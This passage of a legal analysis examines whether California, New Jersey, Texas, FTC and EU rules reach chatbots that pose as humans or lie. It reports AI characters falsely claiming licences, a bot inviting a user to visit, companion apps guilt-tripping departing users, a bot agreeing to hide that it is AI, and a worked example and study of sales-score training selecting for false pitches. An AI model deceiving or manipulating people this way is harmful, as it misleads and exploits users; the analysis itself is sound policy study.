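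The reasonable-consumer condition would have been harder to meet in Thongbue Wongbandue's case. A company is not liable for every odd misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, and if a company targets a group such as the elderly, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would be affected. But unless Meta had aimed Big sis Billie at people like Wongbandue, the FTC would have had to show that ordinary users could believe the chatbot.

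The lonely man has a better argument under section 5 than under California's bot law. His decision to stay up talking is not a purchase, but the FTC notes in its statement that material information can affect conduct other than purchases. Its example is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters. Using a companion app is arguably conduct regarding a product too. This argument would still go further than the older cases, which mostly concern goods that people had bought or might buy.

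### The European test

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading practices by traders, meaning anyone acting in the course of a business. A practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and if it is also likely to cause a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. These decisions include whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union has extended the term to closely related decisions, such as entering a shop. In 2021 guidance, the European Commission extended it further to continuing to use an online service, such as by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, the lonely man makes a transactional decision each time he stays in the conversation.

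The directive does not require intent. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so that he paid for extra days of service. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the error was unintentional and affected only one customer. The same reasoning would apply to a shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy.

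The directive also has no threshold of significant harm, so it covers Dana's persuading a hundred thousand customers to buy leaky boots, which Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act probably misses. If a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, authorities assess the practice from the perspective of an average member of that group. The directive lists infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. It also bans some practices outright, whether or not they affect consumers' decisions. For example, traders may not falsely pose as consumers, so a business cannot use a bot that pretends to be a satisfied customer.

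### Automated messages that posed as people

The FTC brought cases over fake correspondents before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation. In 2014 the dating company JDI Dating settled over computer-generated profiles called "virtual cupids", which the law firm Kelley Drye (2015) describes as a trick to make users upgrade to paid memberships. JDI Dating paid $616,165, according to Reuters (2016).

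Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, did the same on a larger scale. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), its American profiles included about five men for every woman. Staff created fake profiles, nearly all female, from the photographs and details of inactive members. The site had 28,417 of these profiles in 2014. Members with no credits received winks, stock messages and automated replies from them, and had to pay before they could write back.

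The FTC alleged that the company had represented the messages as coming from actual women interested in the recipients, when many did not. It did not have to identify a further lie in the messages, though a claimant under California's bot law probably would. The company settled without admitting or denying the charges. According to the FTC (2016), it paid $1.6 million, half to the FTC and half to 13 states and the District of Columbia, and the court suspended most of an $8.75 million judgment. The settlement also covered charges over a data breach that exposed 36 million users, so these sums do not show what the fake women alone would have cost.

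NGL Labs ran an app through which teenagers invited anonymous messages from their friends. The FTC alleged in 2024 that when few people used the app, the company began sending computer-generated messages that appeared to come from real people, such as "I know what you did." KTVZ's *Popular app banned from hosting young teens in a groundbreaking settlement* reports that the complaint alleged more than 1,000 different fake messages. The company then offered to reveal the sender to anyone who bought a subscription for up to $9.99 a week, but subscribers received only hints, such as the type of phone used. NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $5 million, to stop misrepresenting who had sent a message and to exclude users under 18. The company disputed many of the allegations about its users' ages.

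The facts fit California's bot law unusually well. A California company had allegedly used automated messages to mislead people about who was writing, and lied in those messages to sell subscriptions. The Los Angeles District Attorney joined the case, and the bot law had been in force for five years. Yet the legal blog Inside Privacy lists California claims only under general laws on deceptive advertising and unfair business practices. One plausible reason is that those laws do not require prosecutors to prove that the company misled people about who was writing in order to deceive them about the content of the messages, and did that in order to make a sale.

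These settlements support the argument that consumer-protection law can serve as a backstop when deception is used to sell something. They are weaker evidence of what a court would accept, because the companies did not litigate the theory to judgment. In each case, the false identity also led directly to a paid upgrade, whereas the lonely man's chatbot never offered him one.

### Actions against chatbot companies

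Complaints about current chatbots have focused on false credentials and false promises of safety. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked the FTC and every state attorney general to act against therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) says some characters gave made-up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

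In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which forbids unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the company marketed the service as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that characters calling themselves psychologists and doctors gave minors mental-health advice. The state seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky v. Character.AI* (2026), so the company's state of mind affects the penalty.

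Pennsylvania sued the same company on a different theory in May 2026, alleging that it breached medical licensing rules because a character called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). The state asked the Commonwealth Court to stop the conduct immediately. A licensing case avoids disputes over whether the user was a consumer or made a material decision, but it would not help someone whose chatbot claimed only to be human.

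Courts appear to have decided neither state's claims. Character Technologies has meanwhile filed for bankruptcy. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that their investigation had found potential consumer-protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A month later, 42 attorneys general opposed the company's plan to auction its platform together with the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A bankrupt company may be unable to pay much of a penalty, and an order to change its chatbot has to remain binding after the business is sold if it is to keep protecting users.

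The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive acts, but officials have not described specific conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC's completed cases have more often concerned claims about AI products. In August 2026, for example, it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026).

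### The impersonation rule

Since April 2024, an FTC rule has prohibited materially and falsely posing as a government body, a business, or one of their officials or employees. It also covers false claims of affiliation or endorsement. A scammer's chatbot that claims to represent a bank breaks the rule. Big sis Billie probably does not, because it posed as an invented woman. Dana probably doesn't either, because it does speak for the shop.

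While the FTC was drafting its impersonation rule, commenters asked it to require clear intent and specific knowledge, but it refused. One advocacy group objected that the proposed wording would make it unlawful to attend a Halloween party dressed as a Microsoft executive. In response, the FTC limited the rule to impersonation that is material and "in or affecting commerce". It stated that the rule does not cover impersonation in political or other non-commercial speech.

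On the day it published the rule, the FTC proposed two extensions. One would prohibit impersonating individuals. The other would make suppliers liable if they provided goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that customers would use them for unlawful impersonation. The FTC cited voice cloning and deepfakes as reasons for the proposal, and Legal Dive warned that the supplier clause could expose companies to liability if scammers used their AI tools.

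The technology industry focused its opposition on that clause. Trade groups argued that it would force companies to police their customers and would discourage useful products. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the "reason to know" standard but supported protection for individuals. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier clause "at this time" (Federal Register, 2024). It held a hearing on the other extension in January 2025, the latest step in the timeline in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, by the advocacy group Truth in Advertising.

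The FTC can still pursue suppliers under section 5 itself. It has sometimes alleged that a company provided the "means and instrumentalities" of somebody else's deception, though rarely in impersonation cases. A company therefore faces some risk if scammers use its voice-cloning tool, but no rule defines how much it has to know to be liable.

### Money and priorities

Section 5 has no mental element, but the FTC often has to prove one to obtain refunds or penalties. The FTC sued Ashley Madison under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which courts then read as allowing refunds. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) does not allow them. To get refunds without a specific rule or statute, the FTC must now obtain an order against the practice and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.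 The impersonation rule lets the FTC get refunds faster. It also allows civil penalties, but only if the FTC shows that the defendant actually knew the conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly imply this knowledge.

A private person cannot sue under the FTC Act. Many state laws allow private suits, usually by customers who have lost money, but the lonely man has lost none. He depends on an agency choosing to act, and agencies' priorities change. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which chatbot answers that reflect "ideological objectives" may violate section 5 (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). In the same proposal, it warned companies against steering their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*).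 Section 5 is worded broadly enough to cover a bot posing as a woman, so new leadership can also apply it to quite different conduct. A statute that expressly forbids bots to claim to be human leaves an agency less choice about what the law means, though the agency can still decline to enforce it.

### Deception outside the market

However actively an agency enforces consumer-protection law, the law covers only commercial practices involving consumers. The FTC can generally sue a corporation only if it operates for its own profit or that of its members, which excludes many charities and universities. The EU directive likewise covers only traders who are promoting, selling or supplying something to consumers.

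| Use of a bot that poses as human | Section 5 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A shop sells boots | yes, if customers care whether they are talking to a human | yes, if it is likely to change a transactional decision |
| A free companion app keeps a user talking | arguable | arguable |
| A campaign's fake neighbour urges people to vote for a candidate | no | no |
| A university tests whether bots can change strangers' opinions | no | no |
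| A man has a bot write to his dating matches for him | no | no |
| An employer's fake colleague collects confidences from staff | probably not | no |
| A foreign intelligence service spreads rumours through fake citizens | no | no |

Consumer law can apply to some of these uses when a business is involved. A company that sells fake followers to a political campaign is in business, and a dating app that supplies the man's bot could be liable for deceiving its other users. But the campaign and the man are not selling anything to the people they deceive. California's bot law could apply to the campaign's fake neighbour even though consumer law does not, if a claimant could prove all three aims. Neither law applies to the university, the man or the intelligence service's rumours unless the deception is meant to influence a sale or a vote.

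## Harms that purpose limits leave out

Much of the deception that consumer-protection law misses because nothing is for sale also escapes the statutes written for AI. A deceptive system can escape for five reasons, and often for several at once:

- Its purpose is not on the statute's list.
- It poses as human, but everything else it tells people is true.
- It carries an accurate label and lies about something else.
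- Nobody aimed at the deception.
- The harm is too small, or too thinly spread, to reach a harm threshold.

The table below applies five rules to nine cases. Courts do not appear to have decided any of these cases, so each verdict is an interpretation of the rule's wording. The table assumes that the people deceived were where the rule applies and that the rule was already in force. "Consumer law" means section 5 of the FTC Act, similar state laws and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

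| Case | California | New Jersey | Texas | EU Article 5 | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers run bots with invented life stories in a debating forum | no | no | no | probably not | no |
| Big sis Billie tells Thongbue Wongbandue that it is real and invites him to visit | no | probably not | no | arguable | arguable |
| A labelled chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist | probably not | probably not | no | if serious harm is likely | probably |
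| A labelled companion app pressures users who say goodbye | no | no | no | if serious harm is likely | arguable |
| Foreign agents use AI to run fake journalists and a front research centre | no | no | no | probably not | no |
| A chatbot gives voters wrong information by mistake | no | no | no | probably not | probably not |
| A personal agent writes to its owner's friends as if it were the owner | no | no | no | not for the owner | no |
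| Dana, unlabelled, lies about leaky boots | yes | yes | no | probably not | yes |
| A campaign's bot poses as a neighbour, asks for votes and lies about the rival candidate | yes | yes | no | probably not | no |

The Texas column is the easiest to explain because Section 552.052 requires an aim to incite self-harm, harm to others or crime, and nobody in these nine cases had that aim.

### Purposes that the statute does not name

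In the winter of 2024 to 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers used language models to write more than 1,700 comments, which they posted from accounts that appeared to belong to humans. The accounts' invented identities included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To personalise some comments, the researchers used another model to guess users' age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers did not tell the users, although the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the researchers later decided not to publish their results.

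The experiment meets most elements of California's section 17941. The researchers wanted users to think that humans were writing, and the invented life stories were false content that lent weight to the arguments. Only the sale-or-vote element is clearly missing, because the aim was to measure persuasion. If a supplement company had hired the same team to test sales pitches from the same accounts, the ban would probably have applied. The team could still have argued that the accounts did not meet the definition of a bot, since the researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it.

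The university could rely on the EU AI Act's exclusion for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives research into how people respond to deceptive AI as an example of what this exclusion permits. An authority could argue that the researchers used general commercial models, which were not developed solely for research. The researchers could answer that the relevant system was the one they had built around those models. The exclusion therefore makes a ban on conduct depend on purpose, because the same comments fall outside the act if the only aim is research.

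Even without the exclusion, Article 5 would probably not apply, because it would be hard to show significant harm. Most users lost an argument to a machine and felt cheated when they found out. The strongest case would be that of a rape survivor who had confided in the machine posing as one, because she might have suffered more.

A public university in Texas could probably run the same experiment without labelling its bots. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) places the duty to disclose on a "governmental agency", a term the chapter does not define. It does define the similar term "governmental entity", and that definition leaves out universities.

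Wongbandue's case also falls outside California's law, because it involved no sale or vote. Whether EU law covers it is arguable. He died, so the dispute would be about what caused the harm rather than how large it was. The chatbot said it was real and gave him an address, which plausibly led him to make a journey he would not otherwise have made. Meta could call his fall an outside event that nobody could have foreseen. A regulator could reply that if a chatbot invites strangers to visit it, some frail people will foreseeably make the trip. Whether consumer law applies is also arguable, because the label might have prevented a reasonable user from being misled, and deciding to visit a chatbot is very different from making a decision about a product.

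### Influence campaigns with no ballot in view

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert campaigns that used ChatGPT. It calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a body called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators appeared to control it through an invented person. They recruited local staff who seem not to have known they were working for Russians, and they used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but some of the activity also appeared designed to influence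 domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began.

California's ban would not apply here whatever the purpose, because it covers only automated accounts, and a person who asks ChatGPT for an article and then sends it to an editor is not running one. The editor is also right that a human sent the article, and is wrong only about who that human is. New Jersey's act has the same limit. Even if the operators had fully automated the fake journalists, neither law would have applied, because the operators were trying to make Latin Americans think less of Ukraine, not to sell anything or seek votes.

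Article 5 has no list of purposes, but applying it to the campaigns raises three other problems. The first is the exclusion for AI used exclusively for national security. The European Commission applies this exclusion to intelligence agencies and the private contractors working for them, and a foreign intelligence service might try to claim it.

Proving an effect is another problem. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that questions remain about whether foreign influence campaigns change public opinion. A regulator could avoid having to prove an effect by showing that the operators aimed to distort people's behaviour, which internal reports or instructions to ChatGPT might reveal.

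The regulator would still have to show significant harm. The European Commission accepts that a technique can impair decisions by interfering with how people form opinions and beliefs. But the main harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and it says broader harm to society may accompany them. If a hundred thousand readers each come to think slightly worse of Ukraine, public debate may suffer, but it is hard to name a reader who has suffered significant harm. The case would be different if the forged documents had incited violence against Ukrainian refugees.

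### True messages under a false identity

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to handle her email. It thanks an aunt for a present, moves a dinner to Thursday and consoles a friend whose father has died, signing each message with her name. The messages are accurate except that they give the impression she wrote them. The friend might be hurt to learn that an AI wrote the condolences, and might have replied less openly if they had known.

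None of the five rules would make the woman liable. California's does not apply because there is no false content and no sale or vote. New Jersey's does not apply because nobody is selling, advertising or campaigning. Consumer law does not apply because she is not in business. The EU AI Act does not treat her as a deployer because her use is personal. The European Commission explains that this exclusion ends if the person regularly gains an economic benefit or uses the system as a freelancer, so a freelance journalist whose agent writes to sources would not be exempt. Crime never counts as purely personal, but other unlawful conduct can.

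The company that supplied the agent remains subject to the act. Article 5 could apply to the company if the agent's messages were likely to cause significant harm, but a polite note about dinner is unlikely to do so. The company must also design the agent so that people who interact with it learn that it is artificial. It is debatable whether a friend who receives an email from the agent is interacting with it or only reading its output. The case for interaction is stronger if she replies and the agent answers.

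This kind of deception could also happen in a clinic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a test of a customer-service bot made by Bland AI. In a mock call from a dermatology office, the bot agreed not to let the patient know that she was talking to an AI. If a clinic used such a bot to remind patients of real appointments, it would deceive them only about who was calling. California's bot law would probably not apply. Texas law would, though not through its ban on manipulation. Whatever the purpose of the call, a health-care provider in Texas must disclose any AI it uses in relation to a service or treatment, usually by the day the service begins.

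The Social Research Center misled readers about who was paying for its reports. Humans wrote the reports, and according to Antoniuk, much of what the Center published appeared to be original work that its staff had done in good faith. A rule requiring bots to identify themselves would not apply to this deception, however many purposes it covered, but a rule requiring disclosure of sponsors could.

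### Lies told by a declared bot

Suppose a company that hosts chatbots that pose as therapists, like those on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, tells each user at the start that all its characters are artificial. If a character then claims to be a licensed psychologist, that claim is content deception. The user knows the speaker is a machine but may believe that some authority has approved it to give therapy.

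In California, the disclosure defence would probably protect the deployer, even if the character was selling a paid course of therapy. A claimant could argue that only humans hold therapy licences, so a character that claims one contradicts its label and the label no longer informs anyone. That argument is plausible if the user takes the claim literally, but weaker if the user understands the character as fiction. California's ban would not apply to a free service with nothing to sell. In New Jersey, a clear label at the start satisfies the act, whatever the character says afterwards.

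Texas requires disclosure of AI use in health care, but the state defines health-care services as those that a licensed, registered or certified individual provides. A licensed therapist who uses a chatbot must therefore tell the patient. The duty does not extend to a chatbot falsely presented as licensed, because no licensed individual is providing the service.

Whether Article 5 bans a chatbot that poses as a therapist depends on what it tells people to do. Recommending evening walks is unlikely to cause significant harm, but telling a suicidal patient to stop taking medication probably would. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people may also cover some of these chatbots. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to get them to buy expensive medical products.

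Consumer law has the best chance of covering an AI character's false claim to a professional qualification, because that kind of claim leads people to choose one service over another. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies relies partly on this theory. Consumer law probably applies, but that will remain uncertain until a court rules. A company could argue that its labels and disclaimers correct the overall impression, or that users wrote the characters.

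Deleting the sale-or-vote element from California's law would not close this gap. AB 410, which would have deleted it, would also have required bots to identify themselves and to answer truthfully when people asked what they were. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "indifferent to the substantive content" of what a bot produces. Under AB 410, a bot that disclosed it was a bot could still have lied about anything else. The committee noted that a separate bill, AB 489, dealt with bots that claim to be doctors or therapists.

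Some false claims by bots labelled as AI have nothing to do with a profession. The committee mentions Liv, a Meta character that presented itself as a Black queer mother of two. Critics called it "digital blackface" because most of its creators were white. Users told that Liv was artificial would still not have known who wrote the character's life story. If Liv sold nothing and harmed no one seriously, none of the five rules would clearly cover the pretence. Many people would accept that result, since novels and video games also contain invented characters.

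### Wrong answers that nobody wanted

In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, tested what six leading AI models told American voters (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about matters such as registration and postal voting, and five leading questions that contained false or disputed claims. They put every question to every model once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with information they had checked against official sources.

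| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Most of the remaining answers were incomplete or unclear. The models differed widely, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 giving accurate and complete answers to 89 per cent of the English questions and Meta's Muse Spark to 61 per cent. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the November election as the 4th, a day late. A fifth of the English answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on outdated information.

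De la Fuente and colleagues count the 12 per cent of English answers that were outdated or inaccurate as potentially misleading. That figure may be too low, because it leaves out another 16 per cent that they classed as incomplete. These answers were correct at their core, but a voter who followed one could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The figure may also be too high, because they chose states with recent changes in election law or a history of controversy, where errors are more likely. They also reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have.

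The answers to the leading questions suggest that the companies did not intend to sway votes. All six models usually rejected false claims about elections, and none endorsed them more than 4 per cent of the time. A company trying to help one party would be unlikely to build a chatbot that debunks rumours of fraud but gets the postal-voting deadline wrong.

California's ban does not apply, because the companies were not trying to pass their chatbots off as human, deceive anyone about voting or influence the result. The ban would still not apply if the errors kept thousands of people from voting. A party worker who built a bot to pose as an election official and deliberately give out the wrong date would have all three aims, but in both cases a voter who arrives a day late loses the chance to vote.

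In the EU, a company whose chatbot gives voters wrong information could call the errors incidental hallucinations. The European Commission's guidelines suggest leniency for these only if the company keeps the system out of fields such as elections, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot is deployed in elections merely because it answers questions about them. Even if it is, losing the chance to vote does not fit easily into the guidelines' categories of physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A regulator could argue that disenfranchisement seriously harms a fundamental right, but Article 5 would probably need a wider notion of harm than the guidelines give.

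Consumer law does not require intent, which could help with innocent errors, but it mainly covers claims about a product. When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong date, the error is part of the product itself, so the company has provided a poor service without making a false claim about it. A case against the company would be stronger if it had advertised the chatbot as a reliable guide to voting.

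### Harm that stays below the threshold

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first examined existing conversations and found that users said goodbye in 23 per cent of those with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those in two newer datasets. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest. An app can therefore often tell when its most engaged users are about to leave.

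The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. The researchers recorded the replies to 1,200 farewells, and report that the apps answered 37 per cent of them with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others tempted the user with something interesting, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken.

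De Freitas and colleagues ran controlled chats with a total of 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. The conversations were short, so the experiments do not show what happens to a lonely person who hears such replies every night for a year. They also do not show whether anyone at the companies designed the replies.

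The California and New Jersey bans do not apply if the app clearly tells users that the companion is artificial. Many of the replies also contain no false statement. When a companion asks users whether they are already leaving, it puts pressure on them, which a law against deception does little to restrict.

Article 5 covers manipulation as well as deception, so it could apply to repeated guilt trips. But its threshold is significant harm, and ten more minutes of chat does not meet it. The European Commission warns that addictive design may lead to anxiety, depression and insomnia, but a regulator would need evidence that guilt-tripping replies have such effects over months. Without that evidence, the ban would probably not apply to an app that keeps each of a million users chatting ten minutes a day longer than they want, which adds up to almost seven million hours over 40 days.

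Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. The EU directive prohibits aggressive practices as well as misleading ones, and the decision to continue using a service may count as a transactional decision. In the United States, a reply that contains no falsehood is hard to call deceptive, though the FTC could argue that it is unfair. The EU's Digital Services Act could also apply, since it prohibits online platforms from using dark patterns, meaning interfaces that mislead or coerce people. It would apply only if a companion app is an online platform and a character's words are part of its interface, and neither point is settled.

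The harm threshold also exempts deception that most people want to allow. The European Commission gives the example of security training in which an AI system sends employees fake phishing messages. The training works only if employees do not know which messages are fake. Without the threshold, a ban on deceptive conduct would need a separate exception for this training.

### Whether keeping a subscriber counts as a sale

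Section 17941 covers deception meant to "incentivize a purchase or sale of goods or services". Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and all three tend to grow when users stay longer. If the lonely man's chatbot poses as a woman, without any label, and invents a life story to keep him talking, the strength of the case against the company depends on how closely the lie is connected to a payment.

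If the man opens the cancellation page and the chatbot tells him that she will lose her job unless he stays, the lie is meant to get another month's payment. A renewal is a purchase in the ordinary sense, so the ban would probably apply. It would also apply if a free user had to pay to read the chatbot's next message, much as Ashley Madison's customers had to pay to answer the fake women.

The case is harder when a chatbot keeps a paying subscriber up at night and his next payment is three weeks away. The company may hope that people who talk more will renew more often, but almost everything a business does eventually serves its revenue. If such an indirect link were enough, the words about a purchase would exclude very little. A court would probably require evidence of a closer connection, such as a design document that recommends false life stories to raise renewals.

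The work of De Freitas and colleagues could help either side. They argue that companies have an incentive to keep users from leaving, because longer use makes a customer worth more. But they also found that manipulative farewells make people more inclined to quit, and the company could argue that it would not have chosen such a poor way to sell subscriptions. That argument is not decisive, because the statute depends on the company's aim, and a company that misjudged its customers could still have meant to keep them paying.

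The user of a free app with advertisements buys nothing, but the statute does not expressly require the deceived person to be the buyer. A claimant could argue that the lie keeps the user on the app so that the company can sell his attention to advertisers. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements at the time of the study. This argument fits the statute's words better than their evident meaning, since "incentivize" suggests giving the buyer a reason to buy, and the advertiser never hears the lie. If courts accepted the argument, the ban would cover most deceptive bots on free commercial services, much more than the California Legislature seems to have intended.

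New Jersey's phrase "in connection with" is looser, so it takes less proof to show that the law covers a renewal message. An ordinary late-night conversation is still only remotely connected with a sale.

### Whether changing opinions counts as influencing a vote

California's statute requires an aim to "influence a vote in an election" but doesn't limit the ban to a set period before the election. It therefore covers a bot that poses as a neighbour in February and lies about a mayor's record so that people will vote against her in November. The nine-month gap matters only as evidence of the deployer's aim, since a longer gap makes it easier to claim a different one, such as shaming the mayor into changing a policy.

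When a law bans only deception meant to influence elections, whether an election is involved matters more than how far away it is. An energy company's bots might pose as local residents and spread false stories about a planned wind farm, hoping that the council will reject it. The ban would not apply, because the councillors' vote is not an election. It could apply if the company hoped that angry residents would replace the councillors next year. A claimant would have to prove which outcome the company wanted, even though the posts would look the same in both cases.

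Referendum petitions are a borderline case. Suppose the bots ask people to sign a petition that would put the wind farm on the ballot. A signature is not a vote, but the petition's purpose is to bring about a vote, and a lie that persuades someone to sign may also affect how they vote later. A court could reasonably decide either way. New Jersey's act covers bots that solicit support for a "public question", which fits a measure already on the ballot better than a petition to put it there.

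The Russian campaign tried to change opinions on foreign policy by damaging Ukraine's reputation. Its efforts aimed at Argentina and Bolivia came closer to electoral influence, but domestic politics includes protests, coalitions and legislation as well as elections. If a similar campaign used automated accounts to target Californians, the state would have to connect particular lies to a particular vote. An operator who wanted to stay within the law could discuss issues, avoid naming candidates and stop some months before election day.

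### Where the narrow ban does better

The broad ban also misses cases that the narrow ones catch. Suppose Dana, with no label, poses as an employee and persuades someone to buy leaky boots. The customer loses the price of the boots and gets wet feet. California's law covers this if the shop had all three aims, and in New Jersey the missing label is enough. The harm to each customer is probably too small for Article 5, however many pairs Dana sells, so the case falls under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive instead.

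No such backstop exists for the campaign's fake neighbour. A voter who believes the neighbour's lies about the rival candidate has suffered no physical, psychological or financial harm that would count as significant under Article 5, and consumer law does not cover politics. The EU has separate rules on political advertising, which the European Commission treats as complementary to the AI Act. They require advertisers to disclose political advertisements and explain how they target them, including any use of AI, but they apply to advertising, not to every invented neighbour in an online discussion. California's purpose-limited ban fits the case closely because it was written for bots that lie to win votes, so for elections it does more than duplicate fraud laws.

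A private sale shows a smaller advantage. Suppose the woman with the email agent is selling a sofa on a website and tells the agent to pose as her and invent a rival bidder. Consumer law does not apply because she is not a trader. The EU AI Act probably treats a single sale as personal activity, so it imposes no duties on her as a deployer unless the lie amounts to a crime. California's ban applies to any "person" who uses a bot, and she has all three aims it requires. Her best defence would be that selling one sofa is not a "commercial transaction", which the statute does not define. She could also argue that an agent answering her messages is not an automated online account. If both arguments failed, California's law would protect the buyer from overpaying, although it cannot help the lonely man.

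## Deception that no person intended

A chatbot can learn to deceive customers even if everyone at the company that runs it would prefer honesty. This can happen if the company scores the chatbot on sales, approval or time spent and keeps whatever behavior raises the score, including false statements. The wrong voting dates that de la Fuente and colleagues found were different, because giving a voter the wrong date didn't improve any chatbot's score.

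### How a score selects for lies

Suppose the shop has Dana write 10,000 pitches for its boots, each for a different visitor. By chance, 200 of them (2 per cent) make a false claim, such as calling leaky boots waterproof. An honest pitch makes a sale 10 per cent of the time and a false one 15 per cent, so the shop gets 980 sales from the 9,800 honest pitches and 30 from the false ones. It trains the next version of Dana on the 1,010 pitches that worked. If the new version copies these examples faithfully, about 3 per cent of its pitches will be false.

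Each round multiplies the ratio of false to honest pitches by 15/10, or 1.5. After *n* rounds the ratio is (2/98) × 1.5ⁿ.

| Rounds of training | Pitches with a false claim | Pitches that make a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 12.7% |

A manager who watches only the last column sees the chatbot getting better at its job. Nobody wrote a lie, asked for one or chose one. Something similar could happen without any training if marketing staff tried many sets of instructions and kept those that led to the most sales.

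The result depends on what the score counts. If a third of the customers who bought because of a false pitch return the boots, and the shop counts only completed sales, the 15 per cent falls to 10 and lying no longer has an advantage. If half return them, false claims become rarer with each round. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a related effect in a simulated market of AI sellers under economic pressure. Adding warranties to reputation scores cut deception to almost nothing when the pressure came from platform fees or financial distress, but did not help much in a price war.

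### Training for sales, votes and approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, applied this kind of selection to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, each model wrote competing pitches from descriptions of real electronic goods on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 customers with different biographies, who chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained each small model on the pitch that most customers preferred, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a second version, called text feedback, the small models also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. El and Zou repeated the experiment with campaign speeches for simulated voters and posts about news stories for simulated social-media users.

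The models were not instructed to lie. The sales model had to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description", and the other two tasks had similar instructions. After training, another model, GPT-4o, checked messages about products, candidates and events that had not appeared in the training set.

| Messages that GPT-4o flagged | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
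|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misleading sales pitches, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
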